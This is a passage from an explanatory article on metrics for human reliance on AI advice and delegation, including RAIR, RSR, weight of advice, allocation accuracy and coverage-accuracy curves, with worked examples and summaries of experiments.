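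Cabitza and colleagues found the same tendency when they combined the results. When clinicians disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 28% of the time and kept their own 72% of the time. They seldom gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, and much more often kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. Even so, the advice raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points in the pooled analysis (the paper's abstract gives 2).

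Both papers also report an overall score for appropriate reliance, which gives credit for useful switches, correctly rejected advice and some changes in confidence. The formula is the same in both, but the ECG study's score is 0.52 in one paper and 0.17 in the other. The switch rates and the counts of missed corrections are therefore a safer basis for conclusions.

### When the AI or the items change

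The agreement rate depends on how often the person and the AI reach the same answer on their own, so it can change even when the person's behaviour doesn't. Suppose that, on a set of 100 items, an update makes the AI fail on 12 of the 55 that both used to get right. The AI's accuracy falls from 80% to 68%, and the person's initial answer now differs from the AI's on those 12 items. If the person still switches from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one a third of the time, they will accept 4 of the new mistakes and reject 8. Agreement then falls from 80% to 72%.

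This looks as though the person noticed the AI had become worse and trusted it less, but they respond to disagreements exactly as they did before. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes a typical test of calibrated trust, in which researchers vary how trustworthy the AI is and measure how much people rely on it. If they measure reliance by agreement, the test can show an adjustment that never happened.

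The delegation rate has the opposite weakness. If the person kept delegating the same 40 items after the update, the rate would stay at 40% even if 4 of the 12 new mistakes were on those items and the team's score fell from 76 to 72.

Changing the items can have similar effects. Adding 100 easy items that both the person and the AI get right would raise both the agreement rate and the AI's accuracy from 80% to 90%. The delegation rate would fall to 20% if the person kept all the new items and rise to 70% if they delegated them, but the number of right answers would be the same either way. A hospital that starts sending more routine scans through an AI system might therefore see agreement rise even though its doctors handle difficult scans as before.

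Adding easy items would leave the switch rate at 46%, because they cause no disagreements. But the switch rate depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree. If the AI were right on 12 of the 37 decisive items and the person on 25, instead of the other way round, the same tendencies would produce a switch rate of about 39%. Comparing switch rates between two tasks can therefore be misleading unless the AI is right in a similar share of disagreements on both.

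### The weight of advice

When answers are numbers, people can move part of the way towards the AI's answer. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, for which *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone values a house at £200,000, the AI advises £240,000 and the person settles on £220,000, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person did not change their answer, and 1 means they adopted the AI's.

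The formula becomes unstable when the first answer is close to the advice. Someone who starts at £239,000 and finishes at £237,000 after the same advice gets a weight of −2, although they changed their estimate by less than 1%. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) followed the common practice of replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This prevents a few extreme values from dominating the average, but a person who moves away from the advice then gets the same score as one who ignores it. Campagner and colleagues give a version that uses absolute differences, which scores a move away from the advice as if it were a move towards it.

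Averages also hide differences between people. In a pension investment experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found a mean weight of 0.51 among participants who revised their portfolios. Including the 77 who made no changes reduced it to 0.41. A mean of about 0.5 could come from everyone moving halfway toward the AI's advice, or from half the people adopting it fully and the other half ignoring it.

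The weight of advice can't show whether someone relies on an AI too much or too little without data on how accurate the person and the AI are, because the best weight depends on both. In the model used by *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, a weight w implies that the person considers the AI's estimate w/(1 − w) times as precise as their own, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the errors. A weight of 0.5 means that they consider the two equally precise, and 0.8 means that they consider the AI four times as precise. If the AI is in fact four times as precise and its errors are independent of the person's, someone with an average weight of 0.5 is under-relying on it.

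### Trust questionnaires

Trust questionnaires ask people how reliable they think an AI is or how willing they are to depend on it, usually on a numerical scale. The answers predict behaviour only loosely. The correlation of 0.425 given earlier comes from a fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026). That paper calls the questionnaire a measure of trust, but Sun's later thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls the same responses self-reported reliance. In the same experiment, people who trusted the AI more also tended to use the underlying evidence less, though this correlation was weaker, at −0.29.

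A stronger correlation would still not show that people relied on the AI appropriately. If those who trusted it most also followed its advice most, the correlation would be high whether that advice was good or bad. Raees and Papangelis similarly report in their review that recent evidence gives little reason to use trust measurements as a guide to appropriate reliance.

People may also recognize that an AI is unreliable and follow it anyway. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants who received feedback rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Without feedback, participants' ratings still reflected some of the differences between assistants, but their reliance did not. A questionnaire can therefore help explain poor reliance by distinguishing people who haven't noticed that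 an AI is unreliable from people who have noticed but still follow it, since the two groups need different help.

The timing of trust questions may also matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict how they relied on AI assistance. It instead has people report how much they trust the AI after each decision, to test whether their answer predicts what they do on the next one.

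### What the rates are good for

Agreement and delegation rates are easy to collect and available immediately. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, but it can already see how often its loan officers accept the AI's recommendations. If it also has a good estimate of the AI's accuracy on those applications, it can use Schoeffer and colleagues' formula to calculate an upper limit on the officers' accuracy. When officers accept 95% of the recommendations of an AI that is 80% accurate, at least 15% of all their decisions must be wrong. If they accept 60%, at least 20% must be wrong. A large gap between the acceptance rate and the AI's accuracy therefore guarantees errors, but officers can still accept the wrong recommendations and reject the right ones when the two rates match.

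The delegation rate provides no such limit, because it doesn't measure how well people do on the items they keep. But a change in either rate can be worth investigating. If a reviewer's acceptance rate rises from 85% to 99% while the time they spend on each case halves, they may have stopped checking. If the rate falls sharply just after an update, the AI may have become worse, or people may dislike the new version.

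To find out which, an organization needs to compare the rates across people, kinds of item and versions of the AI, then establish the correct answers for a sample of the cases behind the change. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) similarly recommends that AI-assisted house hunting be measured by both how often buyers save, share or tour the homes the AI recommends and how well those homes suit them when they visit. If buyers accept most recommendations but the visits go badly, they are probably relying on the AI too much.

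## Computing relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) avoid the main weaknesses of the agreement rate because they use only the decisive items and separate useful switches from harmful ones. Schemmer and colleagues proposed the two scores in 2023. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found RAIR in ten of them and RSR in nine.

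### Sorting the cases

Marking each of the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer as right or wrong gives eight possible combinations. The person in the worked example produces six of them.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Items | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 13 | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
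| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) |
| Right | Right | Right | 55 | Not scored |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Not scored |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Not scored |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Not scored |

Both scores come from the first four rows:

RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance) = 13 / (13 + 12) = 52%

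RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance) = 8 / (8 + 4) = 67%

The other 63 items drop out because the person and the AI gave the same answer from the start. Schemmer and colleagues also exclude cases where the person and the AI agree on a wrong answer and the person then arrives at the right one, because they regard this as collaboration, not reliance.

Because these items don't count, adding easy ones that both parties get right leaves RAIR and RSR unchanged, although it raises the agreement rate.

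### Reading the two scores together

Schemmer and colleagues plot RAIR on the horizontal axis and RSR on the vertical one. Someone who always chooses correctly between their own answer and the AI's is in the top right corner, with 100% on both. A person who never changes an answer is in the top left corner, with a RAIR of 0% and an RSR of 100%. A person who always adopts the AI's answer is in the bottom right.

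The diagonal between those last two corners is where people end up if they can't tell good advice from bad. Suppose someone switches at random in a share q of all disagreements. They switch on a share q of the items where the AI is right, so their RAIR is q. They also switch on a share q of the items where it is wrong and keep their own answer on the rest, so their RSR is 1 − q. The two scores add up to 1 whatever q is. A simple measure of how selective someone is therefore subtracts that 1:

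selectivity = RAIR + RSR − 1

For the person in the example, this is 0.52 + 0.67 − 1 = 0.19. In other words, they switch on 52% of disagreements when the AI is right and 33% when it is wrong, a gap of 19 percentage points. (Statisticians use the same quantity, called Youden's J, to judge diagnostic tests.)

Following the AI more often raises RAIR and lowers RSR. If the person also switched, at random, on half of the disagreements where they now keep their own answer, they would make 6 more useful switches and 4 more harmful ones. RAIR would rise to 76%, RSR would fall to 33%, and selectivity would drop to 0.09. The team's score would still rise from 76 to 78, because the AI is right in most of the disagreements. A higher RAIR alone is therefore not evidence that a person has become a better judge of the advice.

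Selectivity still depends partly on willingness to switch, since anyone who always or never switches scores 0, however much they know. If the person in the example switched whenever they felt unsure, RAIR would be 19 out of 25, RSR would be 8 out of 12, and selectivity would be 0.43. If they switched on only half of those items, selectivity would be 0.21, even though they knew just as much about their own ability. Low selectivity therefore shows that people aren't choosing well, but they may still be able to choose well.

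Whether the team beats its better member also depends on how many decisive items there are of each kind. Schemmer and colleagues give this condition:

RSR × items only the person gets right > (1 − RAIR) × items only the AI gets right

The left side counts the correct answers the person adds to the AI's, and the right side counts those the team loses when the person rejects correct advice. In the example the sides are 8 and 12, so the team finishes four items below the AI. An RSR of 100% would only bring the team level with the AI. With RSR unchanged, a RAIR above 68% would put the team ahead, so this person has more to gain from accepting good advice than from resisting bad advice.

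This condition compares the team only with the AI. When the person is more accurate than the AI, the team also has to beat the person, which requires RAIR × the number of items only the AI gets right to exceed (1 − RSR) × the number of items only the person gets right. Both comparisons matter because Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as a yes-or-no property, which people show if the team does better than both of its members. They use "appropriateness of reliance" for the pair of scores.

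### Experiments on how the AI presents its advice

Schemmer and colleagues used the two scores to test whether explanations improve reliance. Participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. For each review, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. One group of 100 people saw only the AI's answer, while another group of 99 also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

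*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes a similar experiment, in which 274 people named the species of bird in 12 photographs, with reference pictures to help them. The AI was right about seven of the photographs. Participants saw its suggestion alone, with highlighting on the parts of the photograph that had influenced it, with two similar photographs from its training data, or with both kinds of explanation. The table gives the results of both experiments, with selectivity calculated from the two scores.

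| Task and type of advice | RAIR | RSR | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, advice only | 30% | 72% | 0.01 |
| Hotel reviews, highlighting | 39% | 69% | 0.08 |
| Birds, advice only | 41% | 89% | 0.30 |
| Birds, highlighting | 33% | 84% | 0.17 |
| Birds, examples | 49% | 79% | 0.28 |
| Birds, examples and highlighting | 50% | 73% | 0.23 |

In the hotel experiment, the advice-only group switched on 30% of disagreements when the AI was right (its RAIR) and 28% when the AI was wrong (an RSR of 72%). Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% RSR as a sign that these people could recognize wrong advice, but the similar switching rates suggest they were mostly just reluctant to switch.

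Highlighting raised RAIR by 9 percentage points, a borderline significant change (p = 0.05), and barely changed RSR. Selectivity therefore rose by about 0.07. Each of the four scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so if their errors are independent, the rise has a standard error of about 0.06 and could be noise.

The accuracy figures are stronger evidence. Accuracy fell 1.6 points from the first to the final answer without highlighting and rose 2.5 points with it, a significant difference. People were slightly more accurate than the AI, which was wrong half the time, so following it more often at random would not have raised their accuracy. The gain was small, though, and the human-AI team still did not do significantly better than people working alone.

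In the bird experiment, people who saw examples, with or without highlighting, switched more often both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Their RSR was 1 to 25 points lower (95% confidence interval) than that of people who saw only the suggestion. Their RAIR was higher than that of people who saw only highlighting, but Casolin and colleagues did not establish that it was higher than with the suggestion alone. Selectivity was no better with examples than with no explanation, so the examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI without helping them choose when to do so.

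They did help people understand what the AI would do. In a second task, participants used the explanations to guess the AI's suggestions for four new photographs. When the AI was wrong, those with good examples guessed its suggestion 34 percentage points more often than those with good highlighting. Evidently, people who can predict an AI's mistakes may still accept them.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes a much clearer case of people following an AI more often without getting better at choosing when to follow it. In the study, 240 participants each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. They received advice from an AI that was correct for three quarters of the cars and based its verdicts on photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and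 from the specifications. Half of each group also received written explanations.

Participants who saw only the verdict followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. Those who saw the separate assessments and the explanations followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. On a plot of these two rates, the line between the two groups has a slope of −0.88, close to the −1 that would result if people followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy was still higher in the second group (66.9%, compared with 61.8% in the first) because the AI was usually right.

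When the separate assessments agreed with each other, showing them raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. People took agreement as confirmation, but it was no evidence that the verdict was correct, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both situations.

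Participants in this experiment did not answer before seeing the advice, so nobody can calculate their RAIR or RSR. The two rates resemble those scores but include the items on which the person would have agreed with the AI anyway. The person in the worked example would "follow" 69% of the AI's correct answers and "override" 60% of its wrong ones without seeing the AI's answers, so the rates partly measure people's own skill. This doesn't undermine the comparison between groups, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. For studies without first answers, Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating them with a model trained on unaided decisions, though this too is only an approximation.

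### Three views and their different results

Raees and Papangelis distinguish three views of reliance. The traditional view includes rates that count all of the AI's right and wrong answers. The appropriateness view is the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Cabitza and other researchers proposed the third and rarest, the dominance view, in 2023 to describe how far an AI sways people's decisions for better or worse.

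The choice of view can reverse the diagnosis. All the figures below describe the person in the worked example.

| Basis of the calculation | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All the AI's wrong or right answers | 12 of 20 = 60% | 12 of 80 = 15% |
| Items only the person or only the AI gets right | 4 of 12 = 33% | 12 of 25 = 48% |
| All initial disagreements | 4 of 37 = 11% | 12 of 37 = 32% |

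The top row gives the traditional rates from the first section, which point to over-reliance. The middle row gives the complements of RSR and RAIR, and here under-reliance looks worse. The bottom row uses the definitions that Raees and Papangelis list in their appendix. An over-reliance rate of 60% in one paper and 11% in another could describe identical behaviour.

Two ratios summarize the dominance view. The first divides the odds that a person wrongly keeps their own answer by the odds that they usefully switch, and the second divides the odds of a harmful switch by the odds of a correct refusal. Both use all items as their base. In the worked example of 100 items, they are (12/88) / (13/87) = 0.91 and (4/96) / (8/92) = 0.48, and a value below 1 is good for both. Casolin and colleagues preferred RAIR and RSR because they measure the same effects more simply. The first ratio is always below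 1 when RAIR is above 50%, as is the second when RSR is above 50%.

The names also conflict, since a useful switch to the AI's answer is called "correct AI reliance" in the appropriateness view and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view.

Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the studies in the review also report final accuracy, and five report accuracy on initial disagreements. The person in the example was right on 21 of 37 initial disagreements, or 57%, but this single figure hides the difference between RAIR and RSR. The review also found that attempts to improve reliance had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. Differences in the measures could explain some of this variation, although the tasks and participants varied too. If papers printed the counts for all eight combinations, readers could calculate whichever measure they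 need.

### Where the scores can mislead

The margins of error calculated earlier were already wide, and short experiments make them wider. In the bird study, the AI was wrong about five photographs. Someone whose initial answers were right for three of them can only have an RSR of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Averaging over many people, or fitting the mixed-effects model described earlier, gives a usable estimate for a group, but a usable estimate for one person requires more items.

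A score is sometimes undefined. A person who is right at first on every item that the AI gets right has no RAIR, because the denominator is zero. Casolin and colleagues enter 50% in such cases, which they take to represent neither appropriate nor inappropriate reliance. This can shift the average considerably. If 80 people have a mean RSR of 90% and another 20 have no RSR, entering 50% for those 20 lowers the mean to 82%. Leaving out people with undefined scores avoids inventing data, but those without a RAIR will often be the most skilled, so the remaining sample is no longer typical. A model of individual decisions doesn't require a score for each person, but it also can't show how these people would respond to disagreements they never faced. Papers should at least report how many scores were undefined.

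The scores also depend on how good people are at the task. When researchers pool all decisions, people who make more initial mistakes count for more in RAIR. Casolin and colleagues illustrate this with two people who each start with one mistake and then see correct advice. One keeps the mistake and the other corrects it, so the pooled RAIR is 1 out of 2, or 50%. If the second person had started with two mistakes and corrected both, the pooled RAIR would be 2 out of 3, although neither person would have become more or less likely to switch. Averaging each person's score instead gives 50% in both cases.

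Easy mistakes in people's first answers can also raise their RAIR, and averaging doesn't correct for this. Suppose someone carelessly gets wrong 10 of the 55 items that the person in the worked example and the AI both get right, then corrects each slip on seeing the AI's answer. They finish with the same 76 right answers, but their RAIR is higher, at 23 out of 35, or 66%. They seem to use advice better only because they made extra mistakes that were easy to fix. Comparing people on the same items and reporting how accurate their first answers were makes this visible.

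With more than two possible answers, people can switch from one wrong answer to another. Someone might call a bunting a sparrow, then change their answer to finch because the AI said so. They relied on the AI, but neither score includes the item. Someone who starts with the right species, sees wrong advice and settles on a third species counts as over-reliant, although they also rejected the AI's answer. Researchers can fix this by recording whether people ended on their own answer, the AI's or another one, and reporting the extra categories separately. Casolin and colleagues add that some wrong answers may be better than others, a difference that counting right and wrong answers doesn't capture.

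People can also adopt advice partially. If the house in the earlier example is really worth £220,000, moving halfway from £200,000 to the AI's £240,000 gives the right answer. Neither the person nor the AI was right at first, so the item drops out of both scores. Schemmer and colleagues limit their measure to classification for now and point to research on forecasting as a way to extend it. One could do this by calculating the weight of advice separately for items where the AI was closer to the truth and items where the person was. A selective person gives the advice more weight when the AI is closer.

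In classification tasks, confidence can change even when the answer doesn't. A doctor who keeps a wrong diagnosis but becomes much less sure of it may order another test. RAIR counts this case simply as a failure, so it helps to record confidence before and after the advice.

RAIR and RSR leave out mistakes that the person and the AI share from the start, which account for 8 of the team's 24 errors in the worked example. The AI's agreement may reassure people who would otherwise have checked their work. Researchers can detect this effect by comparing the group that gets advice with the control group described earlier, which answers twice without advice. If the control group corrects 2 of the 8 mistakes in its second answers and the group with advice corrects none, the AI's agreement has prevented two corrections that neither score counts.

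RAIR and RSR also count all errors equally, even when some do far more harm than others. Suppose that wrongly approving a loan costs ten times as much as wrongly refusing one. Of the 25 items that only the AI gets right, 5 are bad loans that the person would have approved, and 20 are good loans that the person would have refused. If the person follows the AI on 1 of the 5 bad loans and 12 of the 20 good ones, RAIR is still 52%. Weighted by cost, it is (10 + 12) / (50 + 20), or 31%. RSR can be weighted the same way, as long as researchers set the costs before they see the results. If people disagree about the costs, separate scores for each kind of error are easier to defend.

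Finally, both scores judge people by how things turned out, so Guo and colleagues' objection to outcome-based definitions applies to both. Schemmer and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to reach 100% on both, because some of an AI's errors are random. It is fairer to compare people's scores with those they could have achieved given what they knew. If the person in the example had followed the AI whenever they felt unsure and never otherwise, their RAIR would have been 76% and their RSR 67%. Their actual RSR is also 67%, so they gave up no more correct answers than the four they would have given up under this rule. Their actual RAIR is 52%, which is 24 points lower than under the rule.

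## Scoring delegation against the best possible allocation

RAIR measures a person on the items that only the AI would get right, and RSR on those that only the person would. Researchers can also score a whole set of hand-overs by comparing it with the best possible set, which is the one a hindsight oracle would choose. This oracle is an imaginary allocator who knows in advance who will get each item right. In the worked example from the first section, the oracle scores 92.

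Allocation accuracy is the share of decisive items that went to the party who would get them right. The person in the example delegated 13 of the 25 and kept 8 of the 12, so their allocation accuracy is 21 out of 37, or 57%. In the advice setting, with two possible answers, this is the same as accuracy on initial disagreements.

The 57% score should be compared with the results of simple strategies rather than with 50%. Delegating everything would get 25 of the 37 right (68%), and keeping everything would get 12 (32%). Delegating 40 items at random would get 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 12 = 17.2 right on average, or 46%. The person therefore did better than random delegation at the same rate, but worse than they would have by delegating everything. With only 37 items, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the advantage over random delegation could be luck.

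### Why the other 63 items don't count

The person delegated 18 of the 55 items that they and the AI both get right, and 5 of the 8 that neither gets right. None of these decisions changed the result, so they can't show whether the person allocates well.

Counting them all as correct would raise the score from 57% to 84%. Adding easy items would then inflate it further, just as it inflates the agreement rate.

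Some of them would count as mistakes under a sensible rule for delegating, which is to keep an item if you know the answer and hand it over if you don't. By that rule, the person was wrong to delegate the 18 items they could have done and to keep 3 of the 8 that neither party could do. Only 63 of their 100 decisions follow the rule. This figure gives some indication of whether people know their own ability, but it penalizes hand-overs that did no harm.

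These items do affect how much work the person has to do, which allocation accuracy ignores.

### The coverage-accuracy plot

A coverage-accuracy plot shows the team's accuracy against the share of items that the AI handles. This share is the delegation rate, which *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) calls coverage. The left edge shows the person working alone, and the right edge shows the AI working alone. Some papers put the person's workload on the horizontal axis instead, which flips the plot left to right.

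The table gives the number of right answers in the worked example for three ways of choosing what to delegate, at several levels of coverage.

| Items delegated | At random | Unsure items first | Hindsight oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 25 | 70.3 | 76.9 | 92 |
| 38 | 71.9 | 82 | 92 |
| 40 | 72.2 | 81.9 | 92 |
| 88 | 78.4 | 80.4 | 92 |
| 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Random delegation produces a straight line from 67 to 80 right answers. The oracle's curve climbs by one right answer per delegated item until the AI has all 25 items that only it gets right. The curve then stays flat at 92 while the oracle delegates the 63 items where the choice makes no difference. Beyond 88 delegated items, the oracle has to delegate the 12 that only the person gets right, and the curve falls to 80.

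The "unsure items first" curve rises to 82 right at 38 items delegated, when the AI has everything the person is unsure about. It then falls gradually to 80 as the AI also takes the items the person is sure about. The person's actual result is a single point, at 40 items delegated and 76 right.

The vertical distances at 40 hand-overs show how well the person chose. Their score is 3.8 items above the random line, about 6 below what they could have reached by delegating the items they felt least sure of, and 16 below the oracle. Read horizontally, the plot shows that random delegation would need about 69 hand-overs to reach the same score of 76, while delegating only unsure items would need about 23. The person also scored lower than the AI would have if it had handled every item, as shown at the plot's right-hand edge.

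One person's decisions give only one point on the curve because that person delegated at only one rate. Drawing the whole curve requires ranking the items by which would go to the AI first. Confidence ratings provide this ranking, and a finer rating scale gives a more detailed curve than the two levels used here. When an algorithm delegates, researchers vary the threshold at which it hands over an item and record the team's accuracy at each threshold.

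### Summarizing a curve

Researchers usually report a curve's highest point, its average height, or its height at one chosen coverage. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) compared two methods by the average difference between their curves and the difference between the curves' highest points.

The score can depend heavily on whether it uses the highest points or the average heights. In the worked example, the highest points are 80 for random delegation, 82 for delegating unsure items first and 92 for the oracle, so delegating unsure items first achieves 2 of the 12 possible points of improvement, or 17%. The average heights are 73.5, 78.5 and 88.2, which raises the same rule's share to 34%. The average gives the rule credit for doing well at low coverage, where the person still does most of the work and nobody may want to operate. It is better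 to average only over the range of coverage that an organization would consider.

A researcher who picks the highest point after seeing the results will also overstate it, since it is partly due to luck. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) describes the usual precaution for systems without a coverage limit, which is choosing the threshold with the best accuracy on a separate validation set. The researcher then reports that threshold's accuracy on new items.

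### Unequal costs and limited human time

When some errors do more harm than others, the vertical axis should weight errors by their cost instead of showing plain accuracy. In the earlier loan example, a wrong approval costs ten times as much as a wrong refusal. The 25 items that only the AI gets right include 5 bad loans, so they put 70 units of cost at stake, and the person avoids 22 of them. If 2 of the 12 items that only the person gets right are bad loans, those items put another 2 × 10 + 10 = 30 units at stake. A person who keeps both of these bad loans and 6 of the 10 good ones avoids 22 + 26 = 48 of the 100 units. Their cost-weighted allocation accuracy is therefore 48%, compared with 57% when all errors count equally. Delegating everything would give a cost-weighted score of 70%.

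The oracle's curve changes shape too, because the oracle would delegate the 5 expensive loans first, and those five hand-overs would avoid 50 of the 70 units.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* defines a team's expected loss with one loss function for the AI and another for the person. With two functions, the score can also account for the person's time. If handling one item takes time worth a tenth of a right answer, the person in the example scores 76 − 6 = 70 and the AI alone scores 80. The rule of keeping only the sure items, which was best when time wasn't counted, now scores 82 − 6.2 = 75.8. Under that rule, the person handles 62 items to gain two right answers over the AI alone, which is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than the time they spend on 31 items.

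Penalizing time also makes the flat part of the oracle's curve slope upwards. The oracle previously scored equally well anywhere from 25 to 88 hand-overs, but now it scores best at 88, where the person handles only the 12 items that need them.

Sometimes human time has a fixed limit. If the person can handle at most 30 items, only the part of the plot from 70% coverage upwards matters. The highest points there are 92 for the oracle and 81 for delegating unsure items first. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) builds such limits into training by adding a penalty that pushes a system towards a target coverage. This makes it easier to compare methods that leave people the same amount of work.

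### When people delegate and when the AI does

*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, reports an experiment that shows how much the choice of allocator can matter. In Study 1, 449 people recruited online each classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. For each photograph, they chose among ten categories, shown by name and with 13 example pictures. The AI was an image classifier from Google.

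The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group of 149 classified every image alone. Another 154 could press a button to hand any image to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but never saw its answers, and they earned five cents for each correct classification, whether they or the AI made it. The remaining 146 also classified every image alone, but the researchers later paired each of them with the AI to work out what would have happened if it had delegated images to them. The AI would have handed over an image whenever its score for its best answer was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone.

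People working alone were right 71.7% of the time and the AI 77.0%. People who could delegate reached 74.0%, which was not significantly better than working alone and was significantly worse than the AI. The AI reached 87.0% when it delegated to people, and only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. Accuracy stayed above 84% for any delegation threshold between 0.65 and 0.81, so the AI's advantage didn't depend on the exact threshold.

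Fügener and colleagues give 89.9% as the ceiling, which is the share of images that the person or the AI or both got right. The other shares follow from this figure:

- both right: 71.7 + 77.0 − 89.9 = 58.8%
- only the AI right: 77.0 − 58.8 = 18.2%
- only the person right: 71.7 − 58.8 = 12.9%
- neither right: 100 − 89.9 = 10.1%

About 31% of the images were therefore decisive. Each team's allocation accuracy is its overall accuracy minus the 58.8% that both get right, with the difference divided by 31.1%.

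| Who handles the images | Accuracy | Allocation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 71.7% | 41% |
| AI alone | 77.0% | 59% |
| Person decides what to delegate | 74.0% | 49% |
| AI decides what to delegate | 87.0% | 91% |
| Hindsight oracle | 89.9% | 100% |

The allocation accuracies are approximate because they combine results from different groups of people and assume that people classify the images they keep as well as they would without AI. The manuscript also attributes the 89.9% to one group in its results and to another in its discussion. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, so this probably shifts the shares by only a point or two. The accuracy figures also come from the manuscript. The abstract of the published article, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), reports that performance improved only when the AI delegated,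 but it gives no figures for checking the manuscript's accuracies.

Part of the problem was that people delegated very little. When the researchers repeated the delegation condition in a later study, people handed over 13% of the images. If the rate was similar in Study 1, even perfect choices about which images to delegate would have raised accuracy only to about 85%, while random choices would have given about 72.4%. Actual accuracy was 74.0%, much closer to the result for random choices.

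People also chose badly among the hard images. On the 59 images that at least 70% of people classified correctly, they delegated more often as the image got harder, from about 2% for an image everyone gets right to 18% for one that 70% get right. On the 41 harder images, the delegation rate stayed around 18% regardless of difficulty. In later experiments, Fügener and colleagues traced this to people not knowing which hard images they could classify.

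The AI had a better guide to what it should delegate, because its scores were close, at least on average, to its real chance of success. They averaged 0.769, and it was right on 77 of the 100 images. But the comparison between the two kinds of delegation isn't perfectly even. People in the AI-delegation group answered all 100 images without knowing that any would be allocated. In a real workplace, they would see only the images the AI found hard, which might tire them or make them pay closer attention.

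### The threshold sweep on degraded images

An AI may become unable to predict its own errors on unfamiliar material. Study 4 tested this by lowering the resolution of the photographs, which reduced the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. People working alone were right 48.1% of the time. Those who could delegate handed over only 7.6% of the images and were right 51.2% of the time, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.093).

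Fügener and colleagues then simulated delegation by the AI at every threshold from 0 to 1. At 0 the AI keeps everything and scores 54%, and at 1 it hands everything to people, who score 48.1%. Thresholds in between, up to 0.95, did better than either the AI or people alone. The best was 0.50, which gave about 63%, nine points more than the AI alone and 15 more than people alone.

This sweep is a coverage-accuracy curve with a different horizontal axis. To convert it, one would count the images below each threshold and plot accuracy against the share that the AI keeps. The researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results, which normally exaggerates its benefit. The exaggeration is probably small here, because the rule from Study 1 would have given a threshold of 0.481 in advance.

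The low human scores don't show how much the blurring reduced people's accuracy, because Fügener and colleagues collected these data in January 2021 and report that participants were less careful during the pandemic. In another study at about that time, people who could delegate were right only 53–54% of the time on the original images.

### Learning to defer

The AI in these experiments followed a fixed rule, but an algorithm can learn from data when to hand an item to a person. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) credits the founding work to Madras and colleagues (2018). The system learns to classify items and to predict where the person would do better, using training data that contain the correct answer and a person's answer for each item.

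Mozannar and Sontag derived the best possible rule when all errors cost the same. The system should defer if

chance that the person is right > chance that the AI's best answer is right

where both chances are conditional on what the system can see about the item. Fügener and colleagues' rule is a crude version of this, because it uses the same 71.7% for the person's chance on every image. A learned allocator can estimate that chance separately for each kind of item.

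Papers on learning to defer use coverage-accuracy curves as their standard test. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on five chest conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, with a simulated expert. For the expert they plotted, their method was more accurate than the others at every level of coverage. Its accuracy peaked at intermediate coverage, so the expert and the algorithm did better together than either did alone.

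*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) found a similar peak without training an allocator. It used conformal prediction, in which a model gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. A large set suggests the model is unsure, so the system sends that item to an expert. Over a range of settings, the team was more accurate than both the model and the best expert. With one type of predictor, however, loosening the setting eventually produced empty sets. The system sent those items to the expert too, so the expert's workload rose again. Researchers should therefore plot accuracy against the share of items the AI handled, not against the setting meant to control that share.

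### How finely calibrated the allocator must be

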